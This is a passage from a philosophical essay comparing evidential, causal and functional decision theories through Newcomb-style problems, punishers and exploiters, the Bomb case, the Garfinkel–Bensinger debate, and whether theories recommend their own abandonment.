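The same dispute about evidence arises in a case without a predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, imagine that John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him on heads and torture him on tails. Meanwhile, they show him a coloured light on two occasions and erase his memory in between. The light is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red. He knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

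Suppose he sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90 per cent. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second light, and he may have rigged it himself. If he saw red both times, the chance of torture is still 90 per cent, because the second light carries no information. If he saw green first, he couldn't have paid, so the two lights cancel and the chance is 50 per cent. He doesn't know which has happened, so his estimate is between 50 and 90 per cent. Paying is therefore evidence that he is less likely to be tortured, and under EDT he should pay, even though his dollar only makes the light less informative.

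Isaacs and Levinstein think this is worse for EDT than the termite letter because John needs to predict only himself. They admit that their argument fails on the view that seeing red tells him only that he sees red at least once. They agree with Ahmed that EDT doesn't recommend taking a pill to believe that all is well. They object that EDT would have John pay for a signal he himself has spoiled.

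*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes another experiment with memory loss, in which a follower of EDT accepts bets that guarantee her a loss. Beauty first accepts a bet that is equally likely to gain her 22 or lose her 20. She later wakes in a white room and is offered a second bet. If she also gets this offer in a black room on another day, accepting both times gains her 18 in total. If she gets it only once, accepting loses her 24. Under EDT, accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in the black one, so the bet looks good and she accepts it. She loses 2 overall whatever happens, because the gain of 22 comes with the loss of 24, and the gain of 18 with the loss of 20. A follower of CDT ignores what she might do in the black room and turns the second bet down.

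An opponent can also profit from EDT's followers without taking anything they own. *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which a player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "up" or "down". An opponent who is excellent at predicting the player's strategy hears the announcement and scores a point for correctly guessing how the coin landed. The player gets the following amounts.

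| Coin and announcement | Opponent guesses heads | Opponent guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

A follower of EDT says "up" on heads and "down" on tails. The opponent foresees this and guesses right every time, so the player gets 40 or 44, an average of 42. Gallow defends a causal theory on which the player says "up" every time. The opponent then learns nothing and has to guess, so the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

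Weatherson doesn't offer this as an argument against EDT. If the prize of 400 were below 60, EDT's followers would do better, though neither theory's advice would change. He also observes that CDT is now a family of theories that agree about Newcomb's problem and disagree elsewhere. Some of them recommend the same announcements as EDT in this game, so an opponent who profits from one two-boxer may get nothing extra from another.

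### Would anyone bother to punish a theory?

Anybody can write a program that punishes a given decision theory, but an agent trying to get the highest payoff for itself would normally gain more by doing something else. This is a fair reason to expect fewer punishers than exploiters, but it doesn't rule out punishers, because people have motives that the stated payoffs leave out. The government that tortures FDT's supporters in Bentham's Bulldog's example may do so out of conviction, and the philosophers who would laugh at him for adopting FDT would presumably enjoy it.

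An agent can benefit directly from treating others according to how they decide. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, studies a prisoner's dilemma between computer programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each program scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A program called CliqueBot cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If your opponent has submitted CliqueBot, you get 2 by submitting it too, and at most 1 by submitting anything else.

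So two people who want only the highest score can both have good reason to submit a program that defects against perfectly cooperative strangers. Two researchers independently proposed CliqueBot, one in BASIC and the other in the notation of recursion theory, and their versions would defect against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

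LaVictoire and colleagues also offer a more discriminating program, PrudentBot, which responds to what its opponent does. It cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with other versions of PrudentBot, even if their code is written differently, but it defects against a program that always cooperates and scores 3 by doing so. By the usual standard, PrudentBot is an exploiter and CliqueBot is closer to a punisher, although someone could submit either without malice. LaVictoire and colleagues warn that perfect access to an opponent's code is highly artificial and that their results have no direct implications for human beings.

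### Mirror images

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that punishers cancel out. For anyone who pays a million dollars to people who use CDT, we can imagine another who pays the same to people who use FDT. The same reasoning applies to the indirect punisher. In Newcomb's Revenge, a being called Omicron pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, while in Newcomb's Apology, a being called Omelette pays it to anyone who would one-box. Players in both games can also take $1,000 regardless of what they would have done.

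The post gives each problem a weight and adds up each theory's scores. The letters stand for the weights, which sum to 1.

| Problem | Weight | FDT's score | CDT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | *a* | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | *b* | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | *c* | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A million for using CDT | *d* | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A million for using FDT | *e* | $1,000,000 | $0 |

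Subtracting CDT's total from FDT's gives

$999,000*a* + $1,000,000(*c* − *b*) + $1,000,000(*e* − *d*).

If each problem has the same weight as its mirror image, then *b* = *c* and *d* = *e*, and only the first term is left. With all five weights at 0.2, FDT averages $600,400 and CDT $400,600. The difference, $199,800, comes entirely from Newcomb's problem.

The sum is correct, but the equal weights need an argument. Two scenarios can be symmetrical without being equally common. We can imagine one country that fines thieves and another that fines everyone who doesn't steal, but nobody thinks these cancel out when we ask whether theft is profitable. Small differences in the weights can also change the result. If Newcomb's problem has a weight of 1 per cent, it adds $9,990 to FDT's lead. If people who reward users of CDT are one percentage point more common than people who reward users of FDT,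 that subtracts $10,000 from the lead and puts CDT ahead.

Exploiters make the assumption even less plausible. A seller who did the opposite of the box seller would put $3 in the box she expected the buyer to choose. With the same accuracy, she would pay out $2.25 on average for every dollar she took and would soon go out of business, while the box seller would not. If people can make money from a theory's adherents, we should expect more people to take money from them than to give it to them.

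Newcomb's problem and its reverse don't cancel out either, for a different reason. Suppose a predictor fills box B only for people she expects to take both boxes, and everyone knows it. Followers of FDT then take both boxes, like everybody else, and get $1,001,000. So they do better than their rivals in the original problem and equally well in the reverse. One of the post's commenters argues in FDT's favour that its followers stop one-boxing when it is obviously a bad idea. This seems a better argument than the sum, because it needs no assumption about how common the two predictors are.

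Newcomb's Revenge hurts a follower of FDT only if the simulated agent that Omicron consults believes it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. The post counts this as deception. A commenter objected that a simulated agent that knew it was simulated would be useless as a predictor. The reply was that the agent needs to know only that it might be in a simulation, and how likely that is.

An odd consequence, which emerges in the same exchange, is that a follower of FDT has no fixed answer even to a simple Newcomb's problem until somebody specifies which other problems she might be facing and how likely they are. Suppose a small Newcomb's problem has $1 in one box and up to $1,000 in the other, and a separate game pays $1,000,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in the small one. If she sees the small boxes and thinks it equally likely that she is inside a simulation for the big game, she should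 take both. She therefore needs the weights to decide what to do, as well as to compare her theory with others. The commenter accepted this, but wondered why an AI system should assume that its estimates of those weights are accurate.

### Judging theories by the problems people will face

We could ask which theory makes the best trade-offs across the problems that people, or their AI systems, will actually meet, instead of looking for a class of fair problems. We would then weight a punisher by how often she turns up, without having to decide whether she is fair. A punisher who appears only in philosophers' examples would get no weight.

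Supporters of this approach can also combine theories. If one theory does well in cases like Agent Simulates Predictor and another does well everywhere else, an agent could work out which kind of case she is in and use the theory that suits it. The combination would itself be a decision theory that did well in both kinds of case. This works as long as she can recognise the case in time and nobody is rewarding people for how they decide.

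People still looking for a class of fair problems reply that the search has been productive, since one such class led to CDT and another to TDT. They see designing practical methods for an unfair world as a separate job. Both projects can continue, but an agent can learn how much to worry about punishers only from the practical one.

It is hard to say which theory would win on realistic problems. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that FDT would, because the most common ones involve commitment. An employer hires someone only if she thinks he won't slack off later, and a driver rescues a stranger only if she expects him to pay. A commenter replied that FDT doesn't recommend paying a human driver, because she relies on cues such as the stranger's facial expression. These may be correlated with his decision, but she isn't running his decision function in her head. Another reply was that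 one human being may be a good enough model of another. If the commenter is right, FDT loses much of its advantage in everyday life, because most everyday predictions rely on such cues.

The mix of problems an agent faces also depends on which theories other people hold. A box seller needs customers, so she will set up shop where followers of orthodox CDT are common and leave when they become rare. An agent who asks which theory would serve her best therefore has to consider which theories the people around her hold.

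### Living among other adherents

A parable on LessWrong explores this with the $10 bargaining game. Some players, called 9-bots, always name $9, like the rock with "$9" painted on it. A follower of CDT who meets one names $1, because she would otherwise get nothing.

Taken alone, that is hard to fault. But suppose that followers of CDT split 5–5 with each other, and that players who score more leave more descendants. Let *q* be the share of 9-bots. A follower of CDT then averages 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, and a 9-bot averages 9(1 − *q*), because two 9-bots get nothing from each other. The 9-bots score higher, and so spread, until they make up four fifths of the population. At that point everyone averages 1.8, down from 5 when there were no 9-bots.

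A population whose members always name 5 does better than a population of CDT followers, because a 9-bot gets nothing from anybody and dies out. But someone who names 5 among CDT followers does worse than her neighbours. She gets nothing from each 9-bot she meets, while they get 1, and they benefit as much as she does if the 9-bots become rarer.

The parable assumes that a follower of CDT can tell when she is facing a 9-bot. If players can recognise each other like this, they have a reason to disguise themselves. Another example from the forum shows the value of a disguise. Two children grow up in separate worlds full of TDT agents. Alice follows TDT like everyone else in her world. Bob looks like everyone else in his, but a mutation makes him follow CDT. Each plays many prisoner's dilemmas against neighbours who can't tell what kind of player they are facing.

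With the scores from the prisoner's dilemma between programs, Alice and her neighbours get 2 each time because they all cooperate. Bob's neighbours take him for one of themselves and cooperate, but he defects, so he gets 3 and they get nothing. He benefits from their theory, though he hasn't set out to exploit it.

How long this lasts depends on how well he passes for a TDT agent. If his neighbours spot him with probability *d* and then defect, he averages 3 − 2*d*, which is better than Alice's 2 only when *d* is below one half. He also loses his advantage if too many undetected mutants like him spread. If they make up a share *m* of the population, a TDT agent expects 2(1 − *m*) if she and her kind cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate until half the population consists of mutants. After that, everyone defects and gets 1.

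## Is using a decision theory the same as choosing what it recommends?

A person can choose exactly as a decision theory recommends without using it, so someone who wants to penalize the theory's adherents has to look at their reasoning as well as their choices. Bob, the mutant who profits from his neighbours' cooperation, does well because they can't see how he makes his decisions, though a mind reader could.

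The mind reader pays $1,000,000 to everyone except adherents of CDT, then lets each person take a $20 note or a $10 note. Nora has never worked out the effects of her options. She has always followed her grandmother's rule, which is to take everything on offer, or the biggest thing if she can take only one. The mind reader scans her for CDT's reasoning, finds none, and pays her. She takes the $20 note and leaves with $1,000,020. An adherent of CDT takes the same note and leaves with $20. Both chose what CDT recommends, but only the adherent used CDT. An adherent who miscalculated and took the $10 note would have used the theory without choosing what it recommends.

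When CDT is used as a criterion of rightness, a choice is rational if no other option has causal consequences with a higher expected utility. Nora's choice meets that standard, but she doesn't use CDT as a decision procedure, which would mean listing her options, estimating what each would cause and picking the best.

People also use the names of decision theories to describe which dispositions lead to good outcomes, as when they say that FDT's followers do well around predictors. A disposition here is a tendency to make certain choices, however one arrives at them. Nora would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a mind reader who pays only people who would take one box would give her nothing, even though the scan for CDT's reasoning did not detect her.

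In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses chess to illustrate the difference between a criterion and a procedure. Whoever checkmates the other king wins, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will lose. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, someone could satisfy the utilitarian standard in every choice without ever having heard of utilitarianism.

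### Standards and methods in ethics

Moral philosophers developed this distinction in the debate over consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton distinguished consequentialism as a standard for judging acts from the advice to decide by calculating results. A person who calculates all the time may be a poor friend and a cold parent, and so do less good. Railton thought she could keep the standard without constantly calculating.

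In the first chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells everyone to make themselves believe some other theory. Decision theorists now use the word for a theory that, by its own standard, agents should not use to make decisions. Parfit denied that a self-effacing theory must be mistaken, because a theory can be true without being good for the people who believe it.

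He even imagined a punisher, Satan, who rules the universe and knows which theory of rationality is best. Satan cannot change which theory is best, but he makes believing it have bad effects, as judged by that same theory. The demon in Schwarz's example, who tortures those who perfectly follow the correct theory, is similar.

Chess and friendship are imperfect models for Newcomb's problem. A chess beginner's rules of thumb help her meet the standard of success, checkmate, more often, but a player who could calculate every line would not need them. In Newcomb's problem, even an agent who could calculate without limit would get richer by being disposed to act in ways that are irrational by CDT's standard.

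Parfit gives a closer example. Clare loves her child, and gives him a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. If she would do less good over her life by ceasing to love him, a consequentialist should approve of her disposition but still judge this act wrong. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. A defender of CDT can say much the same about someone who has trained herself to take one box.

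### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill thinks that FDT, read as a standard for acts, breaks a rule that every decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this rule, a person who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each option will give her should choose the option that gives her the most. Because nothing is uncertain, she doesn't need to calculate expected utilities.

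In his example, Bomb, a person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but it costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take. If the predictor expected her to take the right box, it put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise it put nothing in it. The predictor's forecasts fail once in a trillion trillion times. It left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box and had therefore put a bomb in the left. She is alone in the universe, is happy, and will never meet another predictor.

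Followers of CDT and EDT pay $100 and live. A follower of FDT takes the left box. She compares the outputs her decision function could have for this situation. If the output is "right", the predictor almost certainly foresees it, and she loses $100. If the output is "left", the predictor almost certainly leaves the box empty, and she loses nothing. Only if the forecast fails does she burn. Writing *L* for the dollar value she puts on escaping that death, the expected losses are

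about $100 for "right" and *L* ÷ 10²⁴ for "left".

She therefore takes the left box unless *L* is more than $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

FDT already violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, since its follower sees $1,000 and leaves it behind. Bomb has the same structure, but the loss is much greater. MacAskill seems right that the principle could easily allow for near-certainty, which answers the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything she observes. Few people would think a tiny chance that the bomb was a hallucination made it wise to take the left box.

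The original story is unclear about what the simulated person sees. If she saw no bomb, her choice shows little about what the real person would do in front of one. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) makes the forecast explicitly about what the person would do on seeing the bomb. In his version, the right-hand box sprays her living room with glitter, which takes hours to clean up. He also drops the simulation, because the argument doesn't need it.

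This last change removes a defence offered by some supporters of FDT, who say that the person can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking the left box would save the real person $100 and burn nobody. Guaranteed Payoffs would then not apply, because she would be uncertain of her situation. Bentham's Bulldog answers by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious person knows she is the real one. A commenter objected that if she could tell the difference, her choice might depend on it, and the simulation would be a poor guide to what she does. That is a fair objection to the stipulation, but it doesn't save the defence if the predictor makes near-perfect forecasts without simulating anyone.

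Demski defends FDT's recommendation by his usual standard, judging a policy as it looks before anyone has looked in the boxes. A person whose policy is to take the left box does better than a person who takes the right one, except in one case out of a trillion trillion. He compares someone who complains about that case to a gambler who accepts a bet at very good odds, loses, and then says the bet was unreasonable.

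The comparison leaves out that the gambler has already lost and can do nothing about it, while the person in front of the boxes can still take the right-hand box and live. Demski's argument shows that the person's policy was a good gamble. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs can agree and still think she should break with the policy now that she is in the one case where following it would kill her.

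Bentham's Bulldog has an example in which a defender of FDT can't reply that the bad outcome is rare. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9 per cent of the time wakes a person only if he expects her to cut off her own leg, thirty years later, for no further benefit. A follower of FDT wakes up, lives for thirty years and then cuts off her leg. Nearly all people with FDT's policy lose a leg in this case, whereas in Bomb they almost never burn, but they also get thirty years that other people don't. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the ride required only a $1,000 payment, and it may trouble people who were happy to pay the driver.

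### Judging acts, people and procedures

MacAskill thinks some of the disagreement arises because Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle on what they are judging. Sometimes they compare how much utility FDT's followers get. At other times they ask how an agent would do on average if she faced one problem repeatedly, or how much utility a theory tends to produce in practice. Schwarz reads them as measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour, which is neither a single act nor a train of thought, by how good it is for the agent.

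Yudkowsky and Soares argue that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will then get more of what she wants. They think it would be strange if a different theory were correct, and imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks so that their children won't adopt the correct theory and suffer for it.

MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the daughter's surroundings. If she were going to face boxes whose contents her parent had already seen and she had not, the parent should hope that she follows CDT. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, the parent should hope that she follows anything else. He adds that nobody should want her to apply any of these theories from moment to moment, because a human brain couldn't do the calculations and she would do better with rough rules. On this reading of the argument,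 a punisher is just another part of the daughter's surroundings, and the parent's hopes don't settle which choices are rational.

MacAskill's own proposal, which he calls global CDT, is to judge everything separately by the same standard. The right act is the one with the best expected effects, and the same goes for the right character, rule or procedure. In a prisoner's dilemma, betraying the other player can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, since other people may notice someone's character and treat them accordingly. In MacAskill's view, cooperating is then an irrational act that comes from a disposition it is rational to have, so no single thing is both rational and irrational.

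Schmied instead suggests using decision theory to evaluate choices and treating FDT as a theory of what a person should commit herself to. On this view, someone who burns in front of the boxes is being faithful to her earlier self, and we need not call her choice rational in the ordinary sense. Schmied objects that global CDT splits FDT's single idea, that one should act as one would have wanted to commit oneself to act, into many separate evaluations. He also thinks it gives the wrong answer in some versions of counterfactual mugging. If the coin was always bound to land as it did, global CDT gives no weight to the other outcome once a person has seen the result, even when she is evaluating her dispositions.

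Supporters of FDT may not want this peace offering. One commenter wrote that winning the argument over what "rational" means mattered more than making FDT's recommendations easier to accept. Schmied himself says his framing isn't the one he prefers.

### The exchange between Garfinkel and Bensinger

In November 2019, two months after MacAskill's essay appeared, Ben Garfinkel and Rob Bensinger argued online about whether a theory's poor results count against it as a standard. Garfinkel is a researcher with some sympathy for CDT, and Bensinger was a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garfinkel used the label R_CDT for the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. He used P_CDT for a decision procedure that produces only decisions that are rational according to R_CDT.

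Garfinkel thought philosophers who defend CDT usually mean R_CDT, while people who work on AI safety usually mean P_CDT. Someone can accept R_CDT and still refuse to build a machine that runs P_CDT, because building a different machine may have better effects. Garfinkel said he and the few other CDT supporters he knew took this position.

He then set out what an argument from P_CDT's failures to the falsity of R_CDT would need.

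1. Over their lives, agents who use P_CDT get less expected utility than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use whatever procedure will get them the most expected utility over their lives.
3. So agents should not use P_CDT.
4. If agents should not use the procedure that goes with a criterion, the criterion is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

Garfinkel did not dispute the argument through step 3. Step 4, which he called No Self-Effacement, is a separate assumption, and he saw no good reason to accept it. He pointed out that philosophers rarely treat self-effacement as decisive against a theory in ethics. Many think utilitarianism is self-effacing, because calculating takes time and effort and people dislike those who do it, but few conclude from this alone that utilitarianism is false.

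He preferred a principle he called Don't Make Things Worse, under which a decision isn't rational if it would definitely make things worse. This conflicts with No Self-Effacement, under which a procedure that is rational to adopt produces only rational choices. Suppose it would be rational, before any forecast, to commit to a procedure that chooses the box with the bomb. No Self-Effacement then implies that choosing the bomb is rational when the time comes, while Don't Make Things Worse implies that it isn't.

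Garfinkel supported his preference with a variant of Bomb in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if he expects a person to open it, and a bomb if he expects the person to leave it closed. Garfinkel thought it deeply irrational to open the box after seeing the bomb. But he saw nothing odd in taking a pill beforehand that would turn a person into someone who would open it, since the pill makes the million more likely. He said he was describing his intuitions and had no further argument for them.

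Another participant doubted that these intuitions are that specific. "A rational person would not make a decision that definitely makes things worse" sounds as plausible as Garfinkel's principle, and it is about people. If our intuition doesn't distinguish a rational decision from the decision of a rational person, it counts partly against R_CDT, which approves of becoming a person who makes such decisions. Garfinkel answered that his own intuition did distinguish them. The principle therefore has less authority than it first seems to, because readers have to check whether they share his intuition about the pill as well as the one about the bomb.

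### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger argued mainly that FDT gets people more utility, so anyone who cares about anything more than "which ritual do I use to make my decisions?" should prefer it. He placed this argument in the tradition of success-first decision theory, whose supporters judge theories by how well agents do when they use them. His secondary objection was that CDT doesn't endorse its own procedure.

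Garfinkel replied, much as MacAskill had, that the theories measure expected utility differently, so someone who judges procedures by the effects of adopting them may rank them differently from someone who also counts correlations. Bensinger proposed comparing the average utility that agents actually get. Garfinkel then asked whether someone who takes a foolish gamble and wins has decided more rationally than someone who takes a sensible one and loses.

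Averaging over many trials largely removes the effect of luck, so Garfinkel's gamblers are not a serious problem for Bensinger. But we still have to decide which trials to include, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to compare only people who face the same boxes, so Rachel and Irene could both accept Bensinger's measure and still disagree.

Bensinger also rejected the idea that FDT is only a procedure. He said that he and his colleagues were mainly interested in the criterion, and that this was part of why the theory is named "functional" and not "algorithmic" decision theory. A function relates inputs to outputs, and many algorithms can compute the same one. FDT specifies what an agent should output, and she may use any way of thinking to reach it. A follower of FDT can therefore cooperate with someone whose choices match FDT's recommendations in the relevant situations,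 even if that person reasons completely differently.

The main papers partly support him. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a normative theory, which is how defenders of CDT present theirs. Levinstein and Soares also describe it in terms of outputs. Yudkowsky has since denied that FDT compares algorithms while CDT compares acts. In his view, an agent running FDT treats her algorithm as fixed and asks what its output should be.

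If FDT is a theory about outputs, then a mind reader who scans for a particular train of thought is looking for something the theory doesn't require. The same is true of CDT. Even Garfinkel's P_CDT is broader than the reasoning the mind reader looks for, since he defines it by the decisions it produces. Nora's rule might count as P_CDT in every situation she actually meets.

The two men still disagreed about whether choosing well and building a good chooser are different tasks. Garfinkel imagined someone who builds twin machines to face each other in a prisoner's dilemma and wants both to succeed. Under R_CDT, the builder should make them cooperate, because her decision causes both machines to behave that way. But each twin, deciding for itself, can affect only its own move, so under R_CDT it should defect.

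Bensinger thought it was a mistake to give this difference much philosophical weight. The rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator, and he saw no reason why the rules of good decision-making should change when somebody delegates a decision to a machine. Garfinkel agreed that people and machines don't need different standards. The same standard gives different answers for the builder and the twin in his examples because their acts have different effects. The analogy with arithmetic doesn't show that those answers must be the same.

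There may also be no correct criterion. One participant pointed out that no criterion has all the attractive properties Garfinkel wanted. Kenneth Arrow proved something similar about voting systems, and few people now look for the one perfect system. Garfinkel compared himself to someone who believes that a politician is hopelessly incompetent and is also successfully carrying out an evil long-term plan. This person should drop one of the beliefs after noticing the tension, but needn't doubt that the politician exists. The participant replied that we have independent evidence that politicians exist, and asked what similar evidence we have for a single correct criterion.

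### Advice for an act and the design of a policy

One proposed resolution is that CDT and UDT answer different questions. In *Coherent Care*, Demski attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations with him, and finds a similar one in Cole Wyeth's work. Wyeth distinguishes action theory, policy theory and agent theory, which he thinks should be separate fields. On this view, CDT and EDT identify the best act given what a person now knows, and UDT identifies the best policy for responding to whatever she might learn. In Bomb, "take the right box" would be the correct answer to the first question and "have the policy of taking the left box" the correct answer to the second.

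Demski thinks this reconciliation is too easy. He associates the question about acts with an adviser who looks at a person's beliefs and options at one moment and tells her what to do. Such an adviser can't tell whether an agent of this kind could ever have those beliefs and options. For this reason, Demski objects to putting followers of CDT into the smoking lesion problem.

A designer has to say how agents get into a situation, because she puts a procedure into the problem and watches what happens. Demski therefore thinks that the designer's definition of a decision problem is better for advisers too. If we accept that definition and judge procedures by their average results, one-boxing is the better answer in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The adviser then can't dismiss this result as an answer only to the designer's question.

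Herrmann's side can reasonably answer that people who need advice have not always been well designed. Demski himself reads Lewis as wanting a theory that gives correct advice even to people who are slightly irrational, at least in what they know about themselves. Demski replies that designers don't build in flaws on purpose. That gives a designer good reason to ignore such people, but it gives an adviser none, since the woman looking at the bomb can't go back and ask for a better policy.

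Demski's other argument starts from what agents are. An animal's parts mostly work together. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and its heart pumps its blood. An agent's decisions should work together in the same way. If the advice for Monday and the advice for Tuesday make a person work against herself, it is bad advice for an agent whose decisions share a purpose. He tentatively suggests that an agent's decisions are in conflict if some other way of deciding would be better for her at one decision point and no worse at any other.

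This argument seems strongest where a person makes several decisions and is worse off because they conflict, like the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to stop himself from buying a box on Tuesday. It helps less with Bomb, where the person makes only one decision, after she has seen the bomb, so there is no other decision for it to conflict with. A defender of FDT could add the preferences the person had before she looked, but would then have to explain why those should overrule the ones she has now. Demski's principle allows an agent to care only about what actually happens, and to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging for that reason. He counts this as a fact about what the agent values.

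### Who can use the distinction?

Suppose the mind reader scans for FDT's reasoning. FDT's adherents then miss the million, but this has no direct bearing on FDT as a criterion. The criterion concerns which note to take, and nobody in the story does badly by taking the $20. To conclude from the adherents' loss that the criterion is false, a critic needs a premise like Garfinkel's step 4.

The premise that a criterion is false wherever agents shouldn't use its procedure needs some restriction, because otherwise it would rule out every criterion. A mind reader could punish people for using any theory's procedure, so harshly that they shouldn't use it. Every criterion would then be false in some possible world, and a criterion of rational choice is supposed to hold in all of them. Bensinger's standard of success needs a restriction for the same reason. He could limit it to fair problems, or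 judge a criterion by how well people do when they choose as it recommends, whatever method they use.

Under the second option, the mind reader differs from Newcomb's predictor. The table compares the original scan, which looks for CDT's reasoning, with a Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is correct.

| | Reasons by CDT and chooses as it recommends | Chooses as CDT recommends, from habit | Chooses otherwise, from habit |
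|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for CDT's reasoning, then a choice of notes | $20 | $1,000,020 | $1,000,010 |
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Nora gets rich under the scan while doing everything that CDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem, however, she takes both boxes and ends up no richer than an adherent of CDT. People can get the million there only if they are disposed to take just one box, against CDT's recommendation. Someone who keeps CDT as the standard for choices and still meets it therefore gains nothing by changing how they decide.

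The distinction is therefore a better defense of FDT against a punisher than of CDT in Newcomb's problem. Under the scan, a defender of FDT only has to say that thinking in a certain way can leave someone worse off. In Newcomb's problem, a defender of CDT has to say that making rational choices can itself leave someone worse off, and that someone can benefit from being a person who makes irrational ones. She can say this consistently, as Parfit does about Clare and Lewis does about two-boxers. But a one-boxer denies it, so the distinction can't settle the argument between them.

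FDT's defenders sometimes need the stronger excuse too. In Skalse's problem, with FDT as theory X, the opaque box holds $2,000 because FDT forbids its adherents to take it. They take $1,000 from the transparent box, and lose out because of what they choose. Nora could take the $2,000. Whoever filled the box consulted FDT's recommendation to its adherents, not Nora's decision function. The box would still hold $2,000 if her function had a different output, so FDT as a criterion implies that she is right to take it, even though an adherent facing the same boxes is right to leave it.

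So FDT's criterion is harder to separate from the agent's procedure than CDT's is. To apply CDT's criterion to someone's choice, we need to know her options, her beliefs and what her acts would cause. To apply FDT's, we also need to know what function she is computing and who else is computing it. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function if people in the other country use it to mark positive numbers. The machine's physical workings don't determine which description is right.

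A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay answered a version of this example by proposing that we treat the two calculators' outputs as linked if learning one helps us work out the other, whatever the signs mean. This test works well for the calculators, since anyone can translate one display into the other. But it could also link the smoking lesion to a person's choice, because learning what she chose helps us work out whether she has the lesion, and FDT's defenders need to exclude that link.

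## Does a theory tell its adherents to give it up when they are punished?

So far, the adherent could only choose between a $20 note and a $10 note, and neither choice affected the scan. Suppose she knows that a mind reader is coming and can also change how she makes decisions, as a program might rewrite its own code or a person might train herself into new habits. She could then stop being an adherent, and she can use her theory to evaluate this self-modification like any other option.

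The mind reader follows a fixed rule. She would go on scanning people whether all of them changed or none did, so nobody can deter her by refusing to change. (Someone who makes threats only because she expects people to give in is a different matter.)

On Monday, an adherent of theory X learns about the scan. On Tuesday she can change her procedure at a cost of *c*, which includes the expense of the change itself and anything the new procedure will lose her later in life. On Wednesday the mind reader scans her and pays her an amount *M* if the scan shows that she is not an adherent of X.

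An adherent who does nothing gets nothing, and one who changes gets *M* − *c*, which is $995,000 if *M* is $1,000,000 and *c* is $5,000. Under CDT, changing causes the mind reader to find no adherent. Under EDT, changing is evidence that she will be paid. Under FDT, if her decision function's output is "change", she will not be running FDT on Wednesday. All three theories therefore recommend changing whenever *M* is greater than *c*, whichever of them the mind reader is looking for, so each is self-effacing when faced with this mind reader.

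The change can be very small. In the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence will kill a child unless her parent chooses by the alphabet. Yudkowsky imagines that the parent is an AI with access to its own code. It adds an exception that makes it choose alphabetically between two labelled boxes during one hour of one day in 2109, and otherwise it goes on maximizing expected utility. He thinks this change is rational and isn't a criticism of the old code. A human parent might not be able to do the same, because people can't stop themselves from thinking about consequences. A one-hour exception also won't satisfy the mind reader if she counts anyone who follows X for most of their life as an adherent.

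Some agents would never change their theory. Yudkowsky mentions that Isaac Asimov said he would take only the box with the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky also imagines an agent so proud of its clear thinking that no bribe could change its mind. Such an agent is content with its theory only because it values the theory for its own sake. For this agent, *c* includes the loss of something it treasures and is always greater than *M*.

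### Changing what the mind reader looks for

Suppose the mind reader instead refuses to pay anyone who followed X on Monday, before the warning. Nothing the adherent does on Tuesday can help her. Giving up X doesn't affect whether she followed it on Monday, and it gives her no new evidence about that, since she already knows. Imagining her decision function giving a different output doesn't help either, because she was running that function on Monday whatever it outputs on Tuesday. All three theories therefore recommend that she keep X and avoid the cost of changing.

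She could have escaped only by changing before Monday, as a precaution. Let *p* be the probability she gave to this mind reader at that time, minus the probability she gave to one who pays *M* only to adherents of X. The precaution was worth taking if *p* × *M* was greater than *c*.

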